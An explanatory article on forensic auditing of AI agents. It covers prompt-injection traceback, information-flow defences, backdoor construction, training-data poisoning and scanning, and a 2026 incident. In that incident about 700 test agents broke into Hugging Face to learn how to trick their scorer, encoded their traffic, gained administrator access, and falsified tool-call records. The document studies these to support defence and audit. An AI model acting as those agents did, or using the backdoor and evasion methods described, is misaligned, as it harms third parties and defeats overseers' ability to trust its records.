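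The clause about holding other facts fixed matters when two inputs contain the same instruction and the agent acts on the first one it reads. Suppose the agent reads the invoice on Monday and changes the account number. On Tuesday it reads the email with the same instruction, finds the number already in the file and does nothing. Without the invoice's line, the email would have caused the change. But the email changed nothing in the actual run. If the auditor holds that fact fixed and deletes the invoice's line, the file keeps the old number, so the invoice's line is an actual cause and the email is not.

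Researchers have not agreed on a definition of causation. *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (2021) compares twelve. When two passages in the input may have caused the action, an auditor should report what the agent did with each one deleted alone and with both deleted, so that readers can apply a different definition if they prefer one.

### Searching a long context for the passage

The white line was easy to test because the auditor had already found it. An agent's context may contain hundreds of passages, and the auditor may not know which one to delete. Methods for finding the passage that caused the action are called context traceback.

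In *TracLLM*, Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025) tested several methods for finding which parts of an input contributed most to a model's output. They used stories, meeting transcripts and Wikipedia articles averaging 10,600 to 18,400 words. In each document, they planted an instruction at five random places telling the model to give a wrong answer, then cut the document into 100-word passages. Each method had to name the five passages that contributed most to the output. The simplest methods delete each passage in turn, or give the model each passage alone. A method based on Shapley values adds passages in many orders and averages how much each one raises the probability of the output.

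The Shapley average doesn't show an auditor whether either of two passages was enough to influence the agent or both were needed. Suppose two passages together raise the chance of a payment from 1% to 62%. Each gets a score of 30.5 percentage points whether either one is enough or the agent needs both. To tell the two cases apart, the auditor also has to look at the effect of deleting each passage separately.

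TracLLM saves time by scoring groups of passages, discarding the low-scoring groups and splitting the rest in half until only single passages remain. *AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) instead uses the model's attention weights, which indicate how much the model draws on each earlier token when it generates a new one. It averages the highest weights in each passage and repeats this on random subsets of the context, because several similar instructions would otherwise split the attention between them.

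| Method | Named passages that contained planted text | Passages with planted text that it named | Seconds per output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete each passage in turn | 17–21% | 13–18% | 182–464 |
| Each passage alone | 94–98% | 77–83% | 4–5 |
| Shapley values, five orders | 68–79% | 55–63% | 418–1,043 |
| TracLLM | 94–98% | 77–84% | 359–645 |
| AttnTrace | 96–99% | 78–85% | 19–44 |

The ranges cover the three sets of documents, with Llama 3.1 8B as the model. Deleting passages one at a time did badly because four copies of the instruction always remained. No method could find every passage, because some instructions were split across two passages and each method named only five.

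Testing each passage alone fails when passages work together. In another test, one planted text said that Bob's favourite phrase was "No idea" and another told the model to output Bob's favourite phrase. Testing passages alone found 14% of these texts, while TracLLM found 95%. Wang, Zou and colleagues also prove that TracLLM with exact Shapley values finds all the responsible passages if any one of them is enough to cause the output or if all of them are needed, as long as it is allowed to name enough passages.

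These methods always identify some passages as influential. For an honest payment, AttnTrace would still list the five passages that mattered most, presumably including the clerk's real invoice. The auditor therefore also needs to check whether the listed passages contain instructions. Wang and colleagues tried this with DataSentinel, a program that detects prompt injection. Used alone, DataSentinel flagged every clean long document. When run only on AttnTrace's top three passages, it flagged 6% of clean documents and missed 0% to 21% of attacks, depending on the attack type.

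AttnTrace uses attention weights, which customers can't see in closed models, so the researchers ran it on Llama with the closed model's output. With three planted instructions, this found 92% of the affected passages behind GPT-5's answers. They also tried it on a real research paper with a hidden instruction to write a favourable review, which GPT-4o-mini had recommended accepting. AttnTrace ranked the passage with the hidden instruction first after 36 seconds. But because this method shows which text would have influenced Llama, deleting the passage and rerunning the original model gives better evidence.

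*PromptLocate* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2025) looks for planted text without using the model that acted. It splits a document into segments where the meaning shifts and uses a detector to find the earliest segment that makes the text so far look contaminated. It then searches the following segments for data that belongs to the planted instruction. On the banking tasks of AgentDojo, a benchmark for attacks on agents, it recovered 96% of the planted words, and deleting what it found cut the attack's success rate from 65% to zero. On the Slack tasks it recovered 73%. A search took about 11 seconds on average on a modest graphics card.

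PromptLocate does much worse on long contexts. In the AttnTrace paper's test on the Wikipedia documents, 93% of the tokens it marked were not malicious. It also looks for instructions, so it isn't designed to find a false statement such as "our bank details have changed". AttnTrace can find a false statement that influenced the output, but only somebody who knows the supplier's real bank details can tell that it is false.

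### Planted text that tries to escape the search

A thief who expects an investigation could write the instruction so that these methods miss it. AttnTrace tested this with planted texts optimized to produce the wrong answer while attracting little attention. The best versions still worked in 94% to 98% of cases, but the method ranked the planted text first in every successful attack.

The researchers also split an instruction into four pieces and scattered them through the document, so the model had to join them together. The five passages AttnTrace named included 77% to 87% of the pieces. This test was somewhat artificial, because current models largely resisted the attack until the researchers removed the user's own instruction.

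Jia and colleagues tried eight ways to evade PromptLocate, such as adding full stops to break up the planted text or putting the planted data before the planted instruction. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap between the text it found and the text actually planted stayed between 0.86 and 0.96. In all eight tests, they assumed that somebody had already noticed the attack.

### Influence that the agent was supposed to allow

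A legitimate invoice also influences a payment. If the auditor deletes the amount from the invoice, the agent no longer pays 48,200 euros, but that doesn't make the amount an attack. *Influence Is Not Authority* (2026) is about mistaking legitimate tool use for an attack because of causal signals like this one.

Several defences from 2026 use causal tests before the agent acts. *AttriGuard* (2026) attributes each tool call either to the user's task or to outside content. *CausalArmor* (2026) deletes pieces of context to check whether an untrusted passage affects the action more than the user's request does. Their records could help an investigator, but a supplier's invoice will often affect the details of a payment more than the instruction "pay approved invoices" does. The auditor therefore has to check which details the firm's rules allowed the agent to take from the invoice, which may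 include the amount but not the bank account.

Researchers with access to a model's weights can also test the influence of planted text inside the model. *Readable Before Actionable* (2026) altered the activations of two open models at the planted text or just before the action. This lowered the attack success rate by 50 to 56 percentage points, while the same change at a random token changed it by about one point. This is good evidence of how planted text affects these models, but it doesn't show whether the instruction in a given invoice was legitimate.

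### Finding the step or the agent that went wrong

The account number had changed the day before the payment, so the context of the payment run may not have contained the white line. Traceback on that run would lead only to the supplier file, and the auditor would also have to find the run that changed the file and trace its context. *AgentTracer* (2026) aims to reconstruct such chains, from the planted text through the later tool calls.

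If several agents took part, the auditor also needs to know which of them made the mistake. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) collected failure logs from 127 systems of cooperating agents. People marked the responsible agent and the decisive step in each log, and language models then tried to identify both. The best method identified the right agent in 53.5% of cases and the right step in only 14.2%.

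Reading a log is a poor way to find a cause, because an early mistake can look reasonable until its consequences appear. *Who is Introducing the Failure?* (2025) defines the decisive error as the action that makes failure inevitable, but one log isn't enough to identify that action. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) surveys newer methods that change parts of a run and check the effect. CausalFlow replaces a suspect step with a feasible alternative and checks whether the task now succeeds. CAR removes events and replays the rest, using Shapley values to detect events that duplicate or depend on each other.

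A successful repair doesn't settle who was at fault. Suppose one agent reads the white line and passes the new number to another, which makes the payment. In a replay, correcting the first agent's message prevents the loss, but so does having the second agent phone the supplier. Whether the second agent should have made that call depends on the firm's rules.

### Recording where each value came from

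All these methods are attempts to reconstruct an influence after the agent has acted. A firm can instead build the agent so that untrusted text cannot determine which action it takes, and so that the system records where every value came from. Security engineers call this information-flow control.

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system, called CaMeL. For the invoice agent, it would work as follows.

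1. One model sees the clerk's request but none of the invoices or emails. It writes a short program: read the invoice, extract the amount, look up the supplier's account in the file, and pay.
2. A second model reads the invoice and extracts the amount. It has no tools, so an instruction in the invoice can't make it pay anyone.
3. An ordinary program, the interpreter, runs the steps and labels each value with its source. A value calculated from others inherits their labels.
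4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against the firm's policy. For example, the policy may require the account number to come from a file entry that a person has confirmed.

The white line can still corrupt the amount, because the second model reads that line. But it can't add a payment to the program, or change the account number if the program takes that number from the file.

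*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a more flexible system that lets the planning model read tool results as it goes. Once the planner has read untrusted text, FIDES treats its later decisions as untrusted too, and refuses tool calls that require trusted decisions. To avoid this, FIDES can keep untrusted text in a variable that the planner can pass on without reading. A separate model can answer a narrow question about the text, such as one with a yes-or-no answer, which limits how much the text can influence the planner.

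The trace from such a system would be strong evidence in a dispute. If it shows that the account number came from a confirmed file entry and that the program came only from the clerk's request, the auditor can rule out the white line as the source of the number without any replays. This holds only if the interpreter works correctly, the labels were right when the data entered the system, and the trace is complete. If someone labelled the supplier file as trusted after a thief had changed it, the trace would still show a trusted source for the thief's number.

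This protection makes some tasks impossible. An agent can't follow a request such as "do what this email asks" if it isn't allowed to choose actions based on an email's contents. In AgentDojo, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with its security guarantee, compared with 84% for an unprotected agent. The drop should be smaller for paying invoices, since the steps are nearly always the same. The firm also has to write the policies itself.

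### The model's stated reasons

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and reading it would be much less work than running 200 replays. The invoice agent might write that it used the new account because the supplier had announced a change of bank. An auditor would want to know how often such reasoning leaves out the real influence.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model's written reasoning mentions a hint that changed its answer. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note that a professor favoured one answer. When the hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. In a similar test by Chua and Evans (2025), R1 acknowledged the influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without extended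 reasoning. The rate depends on the kind of hint and on how the researchers count a mention.

If an agent's reasoning mentions the inputs that influenced it only 25% of the time, the lack of a mention is weak evidence that an input had no influence. Suppose the auditor thinks there is a 50% chance that the white line influenced the payment, and that the reasoning would never mention the line unless it had. Finding no mention of the line lowers that chance only to 43%.

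A model's reasoning is more likely to show that an input influenced it when the input is harder to use. The evaluation group METR found in 2025 that when a model had to work through a complicated hint to use it, its reasoning nearly always showed that it had done so. Copying an account number takes no such work, so a model could easily do it without mentioning it in its reasoning.

Asking the model afterwards which text it relied on is no safer. In the TracLLM experiments, GPT-4o had to cite the passages that supported its answer. When the answer rested on planted falsehoods, 77% to 88% of its citations pointed to the planted texts. After the researchers added instructions such as "Do not cite this passage" to those texts, the figure fell to between 37% and 55%. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) addresses the same problem in agents that label the sources of their actions. Its reviewing model must also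 examine documents that the agent read but didn't cite, because agents sometimes follow an instruction in a document and attribute the resulting value to the user.

An attacker could also use hidden white text to supply the agent's explanation, for example by instructing it to write that the supplier had confirmed the account by phone. An auditor can check that claim against the phone records. If the agent's reasoning mentions a particular email instead, the auditor can rerun the agent without that email to see whether it still takes the same action.

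## Whether the approved software was itself free of defects and backdoors

Replays, attestation and proofs of inference can't reveal a bug that the approved software already had. To rule out such a bug, the auditor needs evidence about the software itself, such as test results, a proof about its code or an examination of the model for backdoors.

### How many clean tests it takes

Suppose the firm tests its agent on n invoices, picked at random from the kind it normally receives, and the agent handles all of them correctly. If the agent fails on a fraction p of such invoices, and the tests are independent, the chance of passing all n is (1 − p)ⁿ. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) uses this model of software failure.

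The auditor wants to know the highest failure rate that is still plausible after such a result. For 95% confidence, this is the rate at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

After 3,000 clean runs, the auditor can be 95% confident that the agent fails less than once in 1,000 runs. To show with the same confidence that it fails less than once in a million runs, the firm needs about three million clean runs.

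Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, applied this reasoning to aircraft. If a control system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, a single copy would run for over a million years on average before its first failure. With 10,000 copies running side by side, the first failure would still take 114 years on average. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993), Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion with a different argument. Someone with no prior knowledge of a program who sees it run for 1,000 hours without failure should give it only even odds of lasting another 1,000. Littlewood and Strigini also cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

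An invoice agent is easier to test than an aircraft, because it acts rarely and many copies can run at once. If the firm pays 12,000 invoices a year and the failure rate is below one in a million per invoice, the chance of any failure during the year is at most 1.2%. At five cents a run, three million test runs would cost 150,000 euros.

Checking the answers would be harder, because someone has to know the correct payment for each of the three million invoices. The tests must also resemble real use, as Littlewood and Strigini stress. A test suite that never left a session idle for an hour could run three million times without triggering the bug that made Anthropic's coding agent lose its reasoning. Each change to the software also weakens the earlier evidence, because it can introduce a new fault. If the firm updates its harness every week, it will probably never collect three million runs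 of one version.

The 3/n rule also fails when an adversary chooses the input. Suppose a backdoor responds to a phrase of five tokens, picked at random from a vocabulary of 50,000. There are about 3 × 10²³ such phrases. If three million test invoices each contained 5,000 random tokens, the chance of the phrase appearing in any of them would be about one in 20 trillion. The agent would pass every test, and the bound of one failure in a million would be true for ordinary invoices. But a thief who knows the phrase will put it in an invoice, and the agent may fail on every invoice that contains it.

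### Proofs about code

A formal proof can cover every possible input, including those a thief would choose. Engineers write a mathematical specification of what the program must do, then prove that the code meets it. A proof-checking program verifies each step.

The best-known example is seL4, an operating-system kernel (the core program that controls access to a computer's memory and hardware). Its developers proved that its C code meets its specification. The original proof assumed that the compiler, start-up code and hardware worked correctly. According to seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, an automatic tool now verifies the compiler's output on some types of processor, so users of those no longer have to trust the compiler. A separate proof shows that secrets don't leak from one program to another, but it doesn't cover leaks through the time a program takes to run.

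CompCert is a C compiler with a proof that the programs it produces behave as their source code specifies. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) tested CompCert and other compilers on randomly generated programs. Over three years they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs. Every compiler crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others. CompCert's mistranslations came from parts that the proof didn't cover. *A Clever Way to Find Compiler Bugs* (2019) quotes their finding that CompCert had none of the bugs they found in the middle stages of all the other compilers. They spent about six years of processor time testing its development version and found no mistranslations. This is strong evidence that such proofs work in practice, because the testers were looking for counterexamples.

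Proofs have required a lot of labour. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, estimates that designing, writing and verifying the kernel's roughly 8,700 lines of code took about 25 person-years, including new research and tools, and that doing it again would take less than 10. AI systems can now write long machine-checked proofs, which removes much of this labour, and the firm doesn't have to trust the AI because the checker rejects any invalid step. But people still have to decide what the specification should require.

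A proof shows only that the harness meets that specification. If the specification includes the poor rule that lets a thief with access to a supplier's mailbox change the bank details, engineers could prove the harness correct and the agent would still pay the thief. Littlewood and Strigini add that a proof applies to a formal description of the product and its surroundings, which may be inaccurate.

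### Why no tool can check every program

No tool can correctly decide, for every program, whether it ever pays the wrong account. Suppose such a checker existed. A programmer could then write a program that runs the checker on the program's own code, pays the wrong account if the verdict is "safe", and does nothing if the verdict is "unsafe". Either verdict would be wrong. Computer scientists call such a question undecidable, and the same is true of almost every interesting question about what programs do.

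The argument rules out a tool that gives the right answer for every program, but not a tool that sometimes answers "don't know" or a proof about one particular program. Deven Desai, a legal scholar, and Joshua Kroll, a computer scientist, argued in 2017 that developers can therefore design software from the start so that others can check it.

For the invoice agent, the firm could put the essential rule in a small gateway that every payment must pass through. The gateway would refuse any payment whose account number didn't match a confirmed entry in the supplier file or whose amount didn't match an approved invoice. A program like this needs only a few dozen lines and no complicated loops, so engineers can prove what it does. The proof holds for any payment request, even one from a model with a backdoor. It doesn't show that the confirmed entry is right, or that the agent behaves well in matters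 the gateway doesn't check.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Nobody can write a full specification of what a language model should do with every possible email, so nobody can prove that the model is correct. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that in some cases an auditor can't establish even the weaker claim that a model has no backdoor.

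Their example is a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company could add a backdoor based on digital signatures:

1. The company creates a private key and a public key, and builds the public key into the model.
2. For each application, the model checks whether small details, such as the last digits of the requested amount, form a valid signature of the rest of the application.
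3. If they do, the model approves the loan. Otherwise it decides normally.

The company can then sell customers the right last digits. Without the private key, nobody can feasibly find even one application on which the altered model differs from the original, because that would require forging a signature. This works for any model, but the backdoor is guaranteed to stay hidden only from auditors who send the model inputs and look at its answers. An auditor who can read the weights might notice the added signature check.

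A different construction hides the backdoor even from an auditor who has the weights and all the training data. It works on networks whose first layer is a set of random numbers that training doesn't change. The dishonest trainer follows the normal procedure but fills that layer with numbers that have a secret pattern. To tell them from ordinary random numbers, the auditor would have to solve a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe no efficient method can solve.

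*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes that this proof covers only single-layer networks whose weights come from a known random distribution, which excludes existing pretrained models. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extends the idea to deep networks, though the first layer must still be random and fixed. The backdoor lets its owner change any input substantially while barely changing the model's output. Even an auditor with unlimited computing power couldn't reliably tell a backdoored model from an honest one, because honestly trained models of this type also contain such pairs of inputs, and the dishonest trainer differs only in knowing where to find them. According to Bogdanov and colleagues, constructions that cover language models exist, but they require a way of scrambling programs that is far too inefficient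 to use.

These theorems mean that an auditor can't assume a clean test rules out a backdoor in every possible model. They don't show that the invoice agent's model has a backdoor, or that anyone could hide one in it this well. An auditor could check the training instead. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the trainer could prove that it ran the agreed procedure with random numbers supplied by someone else. This would take much more work than ordinary training, and it wouldn't help a customer who also relies on the trainer to choose the procedure.

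### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares removing a backdoor without detecting it to washing hands without first checking for germs.

For example, suppose a program that adds and subtracts whole numbers, wrapping around to zero at some large limit, is wrong on 15% of inputs, and the user wants to add 48,200 and 1,800. The user picks a random number, such as 7,310, and asks the program for 48,200 + 7,310 and for 1,800 − 7,310, then asks it to add the two results. The random number cancels out. An attacker who planted an error for 48,200 + 1,800 gains nothing, because the user never asks the program to add those two numbers.

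All three answers are right about 61% of the time. If the user repeats the procedure with new random numbers and takes the most common result, the chance of error falls to about 1% after 100 repeats.

The paper extends this approach to models that predict numbers or categories. Its local version produces a clean answer for one input without repairing the whole model, which would suit an auditor examining one disputed decision. The method works only if the correct answers follow a simple enough pattern, such as a nearly linear formula or a shallow decision tree. Nobody knows of such a pattern for deciding whether an email about new bank details is genuine, so the method can't yet clean the invoice agent's decisions.

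### Backdoors from poisoned training data

An outsider without access to the training procedure may still plant a backdoor by publishing text that a developer later collects for training. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They poisoned the training data with documents containing a trigger phrase followed by gibberish. Models of every size learned to write gibberish after the phrase when the data included 250 of these documents, but the attack failed with 100.

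The 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. Larger models train on more clean data, but in these experiments the extra clean data didn't make them safer. In a related test, further training on clean data alone slowly weakened a backdoor.

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor that makes an agent issue a command to download and run an attacker's program. They poisoned 0.1% of a training set of 100 billion tokens with ordinary-looking documents, such as notes about software updates, that linked a trigger to the command. They then used only clean data to train the models as agents. One trigger was a rare string of characters, and the other was any file path containing "anthropic", which could appear on a victim's computer without the attacker doing anything. The table shows how often an agent issued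 the command at least once in 32 attempts.

| Model size | File-path trigger | Rare-string trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

The success rate on a single attempt is lower. For the highest figure, the average could be as low as 8%, which is still far too high for an agent with access to a bank account.

Without the trigger, the poisoned agents almost never issued the command, and they did as well as clean agents on tests of ability. The attack still worked occasionally when Hu and colleagues reduced the poison to 0.0005% of the data, or about 500,000 tokens. That is close to the 420,000 tokens in the earlier study's 250 documents.

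With enough labelled examples, an investigator can learn to recognise the triggers of a backdoor planted by poisoning training data, but not those of a cryptographic one. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers attackers who can influence a model only through the labels on its training examples, so the model has to learn from those labels which inputs are triggers. If it can, an investigator who has equally many examples can learn the same thing by repeating the training. Making the trigger rule too complex for the investigator to learn would also stop the model from learning it.

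This could help after a long series of frauds, but an investigator with one suspicious invoice doesn't have enough examples. The proof also concerns reconstructing a trigger rule, not discovering that a backdoor exists.

### Scanning a model for backdoors

The scanner in Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) needs neither the trigger nor any knowledge of what the backdoor does. It works in three steps:

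1. It prompts the model with the special markers used to format chats. This makes the model repeat pieces of its training data, often including the examples that planted the backdoor.
2. It picks out phrases from this text that might be triggers.
3. It tests each phrase for signs of a trigger. For example, a trigger tends to draw the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt and make its output much more predictable.

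Part of a trigger phrase is often enough to set off a backdoor, so the scanner doesn't have to find the exact phrase. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner caught 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produce a fixed output, and flagged none of the 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 21%.

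Suppose the auditor initially thinks there is a 1% chance that the model has a backdoor like the ones in the test. A clean scan would lower that chance to about 0.1%. It would be much weaker evidence about other kinds of backdoor. Microsoft notes that the scanner needs the model's weights and works less well when the output varies. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the assumption behind the scanner's first step on a backdoor that responds to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. The model generated 512 pieces of text without a prompt, and only one was related to the backdoor.

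In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) looks for a backdoor's trigger without running the suspect model. The method subtracts the weights of a trusted original from those of the suspect version and measures how strongly the difference acts on each token in the vocabulary. It then compares the results with those for harmless modified versions. For all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, the top-ranked token was part of the trigger.

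Khilar then trained eight models to keep this measurement low, as an attacker would. The method failed on all eight, and their backdoors still worked every time. The method also requires a trusted original, so it isn't designed to find a backdoor planted in the original's training data, like those in Hu and colleagues' experiments.

An auditor should therefore scan a model before approving it, but a clean scan is evidence only against known kinds of backdoor. A firm that uses a closed model can't run either scan itself, so it has to ask the provider.

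### Chips that calculate wrongly

Sound software can still give a wrong result on a faulty chip. Some processors occasionally make arithmetic mistakes without reporting an error, which engineers call silent data corruption. Google engineers reported in 2021 finding a few faulty processor cores per several thousand machines. Researchers at Alibaba examined more than a million processors and reported in 2023 that about 3.6 in 10,000 caused such errors.

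The auditor can check for a faulty processor by repeating the calculation on a different machine, since a defective chip may make the same error again. At Alibaba's rate of faulty processors, the chance that two randomly chosen processors are both faulty is about one in eight million, and they would also have to make the same mistake to escape notice. If the results differ, a third machine can show which is probably wrong. For a language model, this check works only if inference is repeatable.

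Butler and Finelli consider it reasonable to assume that physical faults in separate machines are independent if each machine has its own power supply and enough shielding. The assumption fails for design faults. Two chips with the same design flaw can make the same error, and two copies of a program share its bugs.

Separately written programs don't solve this problem completely either. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who had 27 versions of a program written to the same specification and ran each on a million inputs. Different versions failed on the same input far more often than chance would explain. Littlewood and Strigini suggest that some inputs are harder, so programmers working separately tend to get the same ones wrong. Similarly, if the invoice firm used two companies' models to check each other, both might misread the same confusing invoice, and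 both might have trained on the same poisoned web pages.

### Showing that a defect did not affect this payment

An auditor who can't prove that the agent has no defects may still be able to prove that no defect changed the 48,200 euro payment. However, a good overall record doesn't show that a particular result was right, which was a central problem in the British cases over the Post Office's Horizon accounting system.

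If the auditor knows about a bug, the record may show that the faulty code never ran. For example, the idle-session bug could not have affected the invoice agent's payment if the records show that neither the payment session nor the session that changed the account number had been idle for an hour. If the faulty code did run, the auditor can fix it and replay both sessions with the same inputs and random choices. An unchanged result shows that the bug made no difference, provided the rest of the replay is exact.

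An auditor can sometimes rule out the effects of unknown bugs by working out the correct payment without the agent. Suppose the firm's rules require it to pay the amount on the approved invoice to the account the supplier has confirmed, on the due date. The auditor can take these details from the invoice, the confirmation and the calendar. If the bank's record shows the same amount, account and date, no defect in the agent changed any of them. This conclusion holds even if the agent contains bugs or a backdoor, provided the auditor's documents are genuine and the rules allow only one correct payment.

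This check takes minutes, whereas it would take millions of test runs to show that the agent almost never fails. It works because the auditor needs the right answer to only one question. The small gateway described above performs the same check automatically before the money leaves.

Proving that no defect influenced a decision is much harder when the agent had to use judgement, as when an insurer's agent refuses a claim that another careful assessor might have accepted. No calculation gives the one correct decision, so the auditor has to look for signs that a defect influenced the agent's decision. If the auditor knows a backdoor's trigger, they can search the agent's context for the trigger or something like it, then replay the decision without it to see whether the result changes.

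Even if the trigger is unknown, the model's internal activity may reveal that a backdoor was active. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites simple detectors that recognised when deliberately backdoored models were about to misbehave. Given one such case and one normal case, the detectors scored the bad one higher more than 99% of the time, and some worked without any examples of the trigger. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), researchers at Inria separated prompts with a trigger from ordinary ones almost perfectly in models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. Their backdoor only made the model switch from English to French or German, and they knew the trigger when they chose which internal features to examine.

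The insurer could also ask a person who hasn't seen the agent's decision to assess the claim from the original documents. If that person also refuses the claim, the refusal is easier to defend, but the agent may still have refused it because of a backdoor.

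## What investigators established after real incidents

After a real incident, investigators have to work with whatever records exist. In four cases from 2025 and 2026, a company had to explain publicly why an AI system had misbehaved or how it was involved in a theft. Outsiders could check some of these explanations much better than others.

### Two companies' records of one intrusion

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. On 16 July 2026, the company announced in its *Security incident disclosure* that an autonomous agent had broken into part of its systems. Hugging Face had records of more than 17,000 events, but it didn't know which model had powered the agent, and it named no operator.

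The operator was OpenAI, which didn't know it either. According to its technical report, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July to ask whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. Two days later, an alert led OpenAI staff to a test called ExploitGym, in which agents try to exploit software flaws. The staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an account with another company. Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so because of the break-in. Hugging Face had also found the same outside account and the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI announced its part in the intrusion on 21 July, five days after the disclosure.

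The match between the two companies' records is strong evidence because the companies had kept them separately and had no opportunity to make them agree. Several thieves using the same stolen credential wouldn't explain why the account and the server name matched too. OpenAI also had no obvious reason to accept the blame falsely.

OpenAI had relevant records before the intrusion. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity from an earlier ExploitGym run, and the on-call staff advised that the run didn't have to stop.

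### Reconstructing 17,600 actions

Hugging Face published a detailed timeline on 27 July, and *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces its summary. The company recovered about 17,600 of the agent's actions between 9 and 13 July and grouped them into some 6,280 clusters. The actions came from the agent's logs on a sandbox (a machine for running code) that belonged to neither Hugging Face nor OpenAI. Hugging Face retrieved these logs while stopping the intrusion, then matched them with its own.

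The agent had full control of the sandbox, so it could have altered the logs there. Hugging Face's own logs were a separate record, but they could confirm only the actions that reached its systems.

Hugging Face used language models for much of its analysis of the intrusion logs. It first tried commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the work because the logs were full of attack commands. It then used GLM-5.2, an open model it could run itself. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* reports that a plain search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets, because the agent had encoded its traffic. Hugging Face deciphered most, but not all, of the encoded material.

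The security company HiddenLayer separately found two public repositories where the agent had left files, through its own monitoring. *Field Artifacts from the July 2026 Agent Intrusion*, HiddenLayer's report, describes a catalogue of 547 objects, 510 of which the company retrieved. Anyone can check Hugging Face's timeline against these copies.

### What later reports corrected

On 26 August, OpenAI published its technical report and three outside researchers published theirs, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The researchers, two from METR and one from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Until then the public had heard of one or two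 agents, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

Hugging Face had inferred from the agent's actions that it wanted to steal the test's solutions. METR, which could read the agents' reasoning, concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could trick it. Many of the agents were already convinced that their own task was impossible. OpenAI's report, published the same day, still describes an attempt to steal solutions. METR's explanation is better supported, although a model's written reasoning can leave out what influenced it.

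OpenAI attributes the agents' conduct to a combination of impossible tasks, unusual persistence and messages from other agents. Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. The association is strong, but testing it properly would require rerunning the agents with only solvable tasks. METR couldn't do this with the model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated it.

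### Missing and falsified entries

METR had about 1,300 transcripts of agents' runs and a copy of the message board, which held over 70,000 messages and files. To check how complete the transcripts were, the researchers picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had produced each one. They estimate that the transcripts contain a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Some of the rest disappeared when the agents' machines were reset. Some transcripts also seem to break off early, and the agents exchanged some messages elsewhere.

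Agents might have altered the message board too. By the time OpenAI copied it on 20 July, agents had gained administrator access to the servers that held it. METR saw agents try to delete messages but never saw one succeed, and considers significant alteration unlikely.

METR found at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, with tool calls that the agents had deliberately falsified. In one, the agent appears to run a command that should print "REAL", but the result is "SPOOFTEST" because a different command ran. The transcript accurately records what the model received but not what the machine did. The agents hoped to deceive a scorer they believed would read their transcripts. All the cases METR found were small, obvious trials, but it could not rule out subtler ones.

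OpenAI's report states that none of the observed attempts to manipulate records of tool use affected the logs shown to its graders and monitors. This is hard to reconcile with METR's finding of falsified results in transcripts that OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI may have meant other logs. Unless it explains the discrepancy, an auditor should give more weight to METR's account, which includes a specific example.

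METR acknowledges weaknesses in its own analysis. The transcripts were so long that it delegated most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. One analysis agent overlooked a large amount of data, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. METR could not rule out that the model had misled it on purpose.

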